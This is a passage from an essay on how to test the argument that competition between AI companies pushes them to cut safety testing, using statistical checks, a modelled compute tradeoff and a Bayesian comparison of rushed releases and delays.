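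The first check would not need decades of data. Suppose a close rival cuts the chance that a company fully tests a model from 80% to 40%, and researchers examine ten releases with a close rival and ten without. The chance that the releases with a rival would include at least as many fully tested models as those without is only about 4%. Smaller effects would take longer to detect. Researchers would also have to compare models that are about equally dangerous, because more capable models need more testing.

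Companies may also react to being measured. As *An epistemic free-riding problem?* (2004) explains, Popper stressed that social scientists can influence the society they describe. If outsiders count days of testing, companies may test for longer without being more thorough.

To test the second prediction, researchers need to measure how fast labs develop AI as well as how much safety work they do. When Gan required every lab in his model to spend 25% of its computing power on safety, the labs spent the other 75% on making AI more capable, up from 50%. The risk of catastrophe fell from 75% to about 54%, but it would have fallen further if the labs had not sped up. A common rule might therefore increase safety work but reduce risk less than its supporters hope.

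*Cooperating against Catastrophe* presents a model in which an agreed pace becomes harder to keep the longer progress stays hidden. This suggests that agreements should last longer when companies can inspect one another's unreleased AI models. If agreements collapse just as often under close inspection, hidden progress was not the main problem.

If a common rule fails, a defender of the race argument can say that foreign rivals were still free to race. This may be true, but the defender should say beforehand which rivals matter. Otherwise the defender can explain away any failure by naming another competitor.

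The third prediction is the weakest test, because leaders might behave alike for other reasons. They may all underestimate the danger or rely on the same inadequate methods. Similar behavior supports the race argument only if it also changes when competitive pressure changes.

### When competition explains every outcome

Suppose one company releases a model after two days of testing and another delays a model for six weeks, as Anthropic did. Someone could say that competition forced the first company to hurry, and that competition for a reputation for safety led the second to wait. Either explanation might be true, but if "competition explains it" fits both outcomes equally well, neither outcome is evidence for it.

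Suppose we are undecided between a theory about competition and the view that leaders' values determine what happens. On the second view, a rushed release and a delay are equally likely.

| Theory about competition | Our confidence in it after a rushed release | After a delay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Competition makes a rushed release 80% likely | 62% | 29% |
| Competition makes either outcome equally likely | 50% | 50% |

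A rushed release supports the first theory because a delay would have counted against it. No outcome can support the second theory, since it is compatible with all of them.

Some strong claims about the race can be tested against what companies do. Tan argues that actors dismantle safety measures when they see the loss from coming second as "infinite". A company that believed this would not accept even a small risk of losing its lead in exchange for more safety. A company that accepts such a risk therefore does not see the loss as infinite, though it may still see it as very large.

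A defender of the race argument can still expect competition to cause both rushed releases and delays, as long as they specify in advance when to expect each. For example, companies might rush when customers can't judge how safe a model is, and take longer when customers can. Researchers could then compare companies that sell mainly to banks, which inspect what they buy, with companies that sell mainly to the public. If the two groups rush equally often, this version of the theory is wrong.
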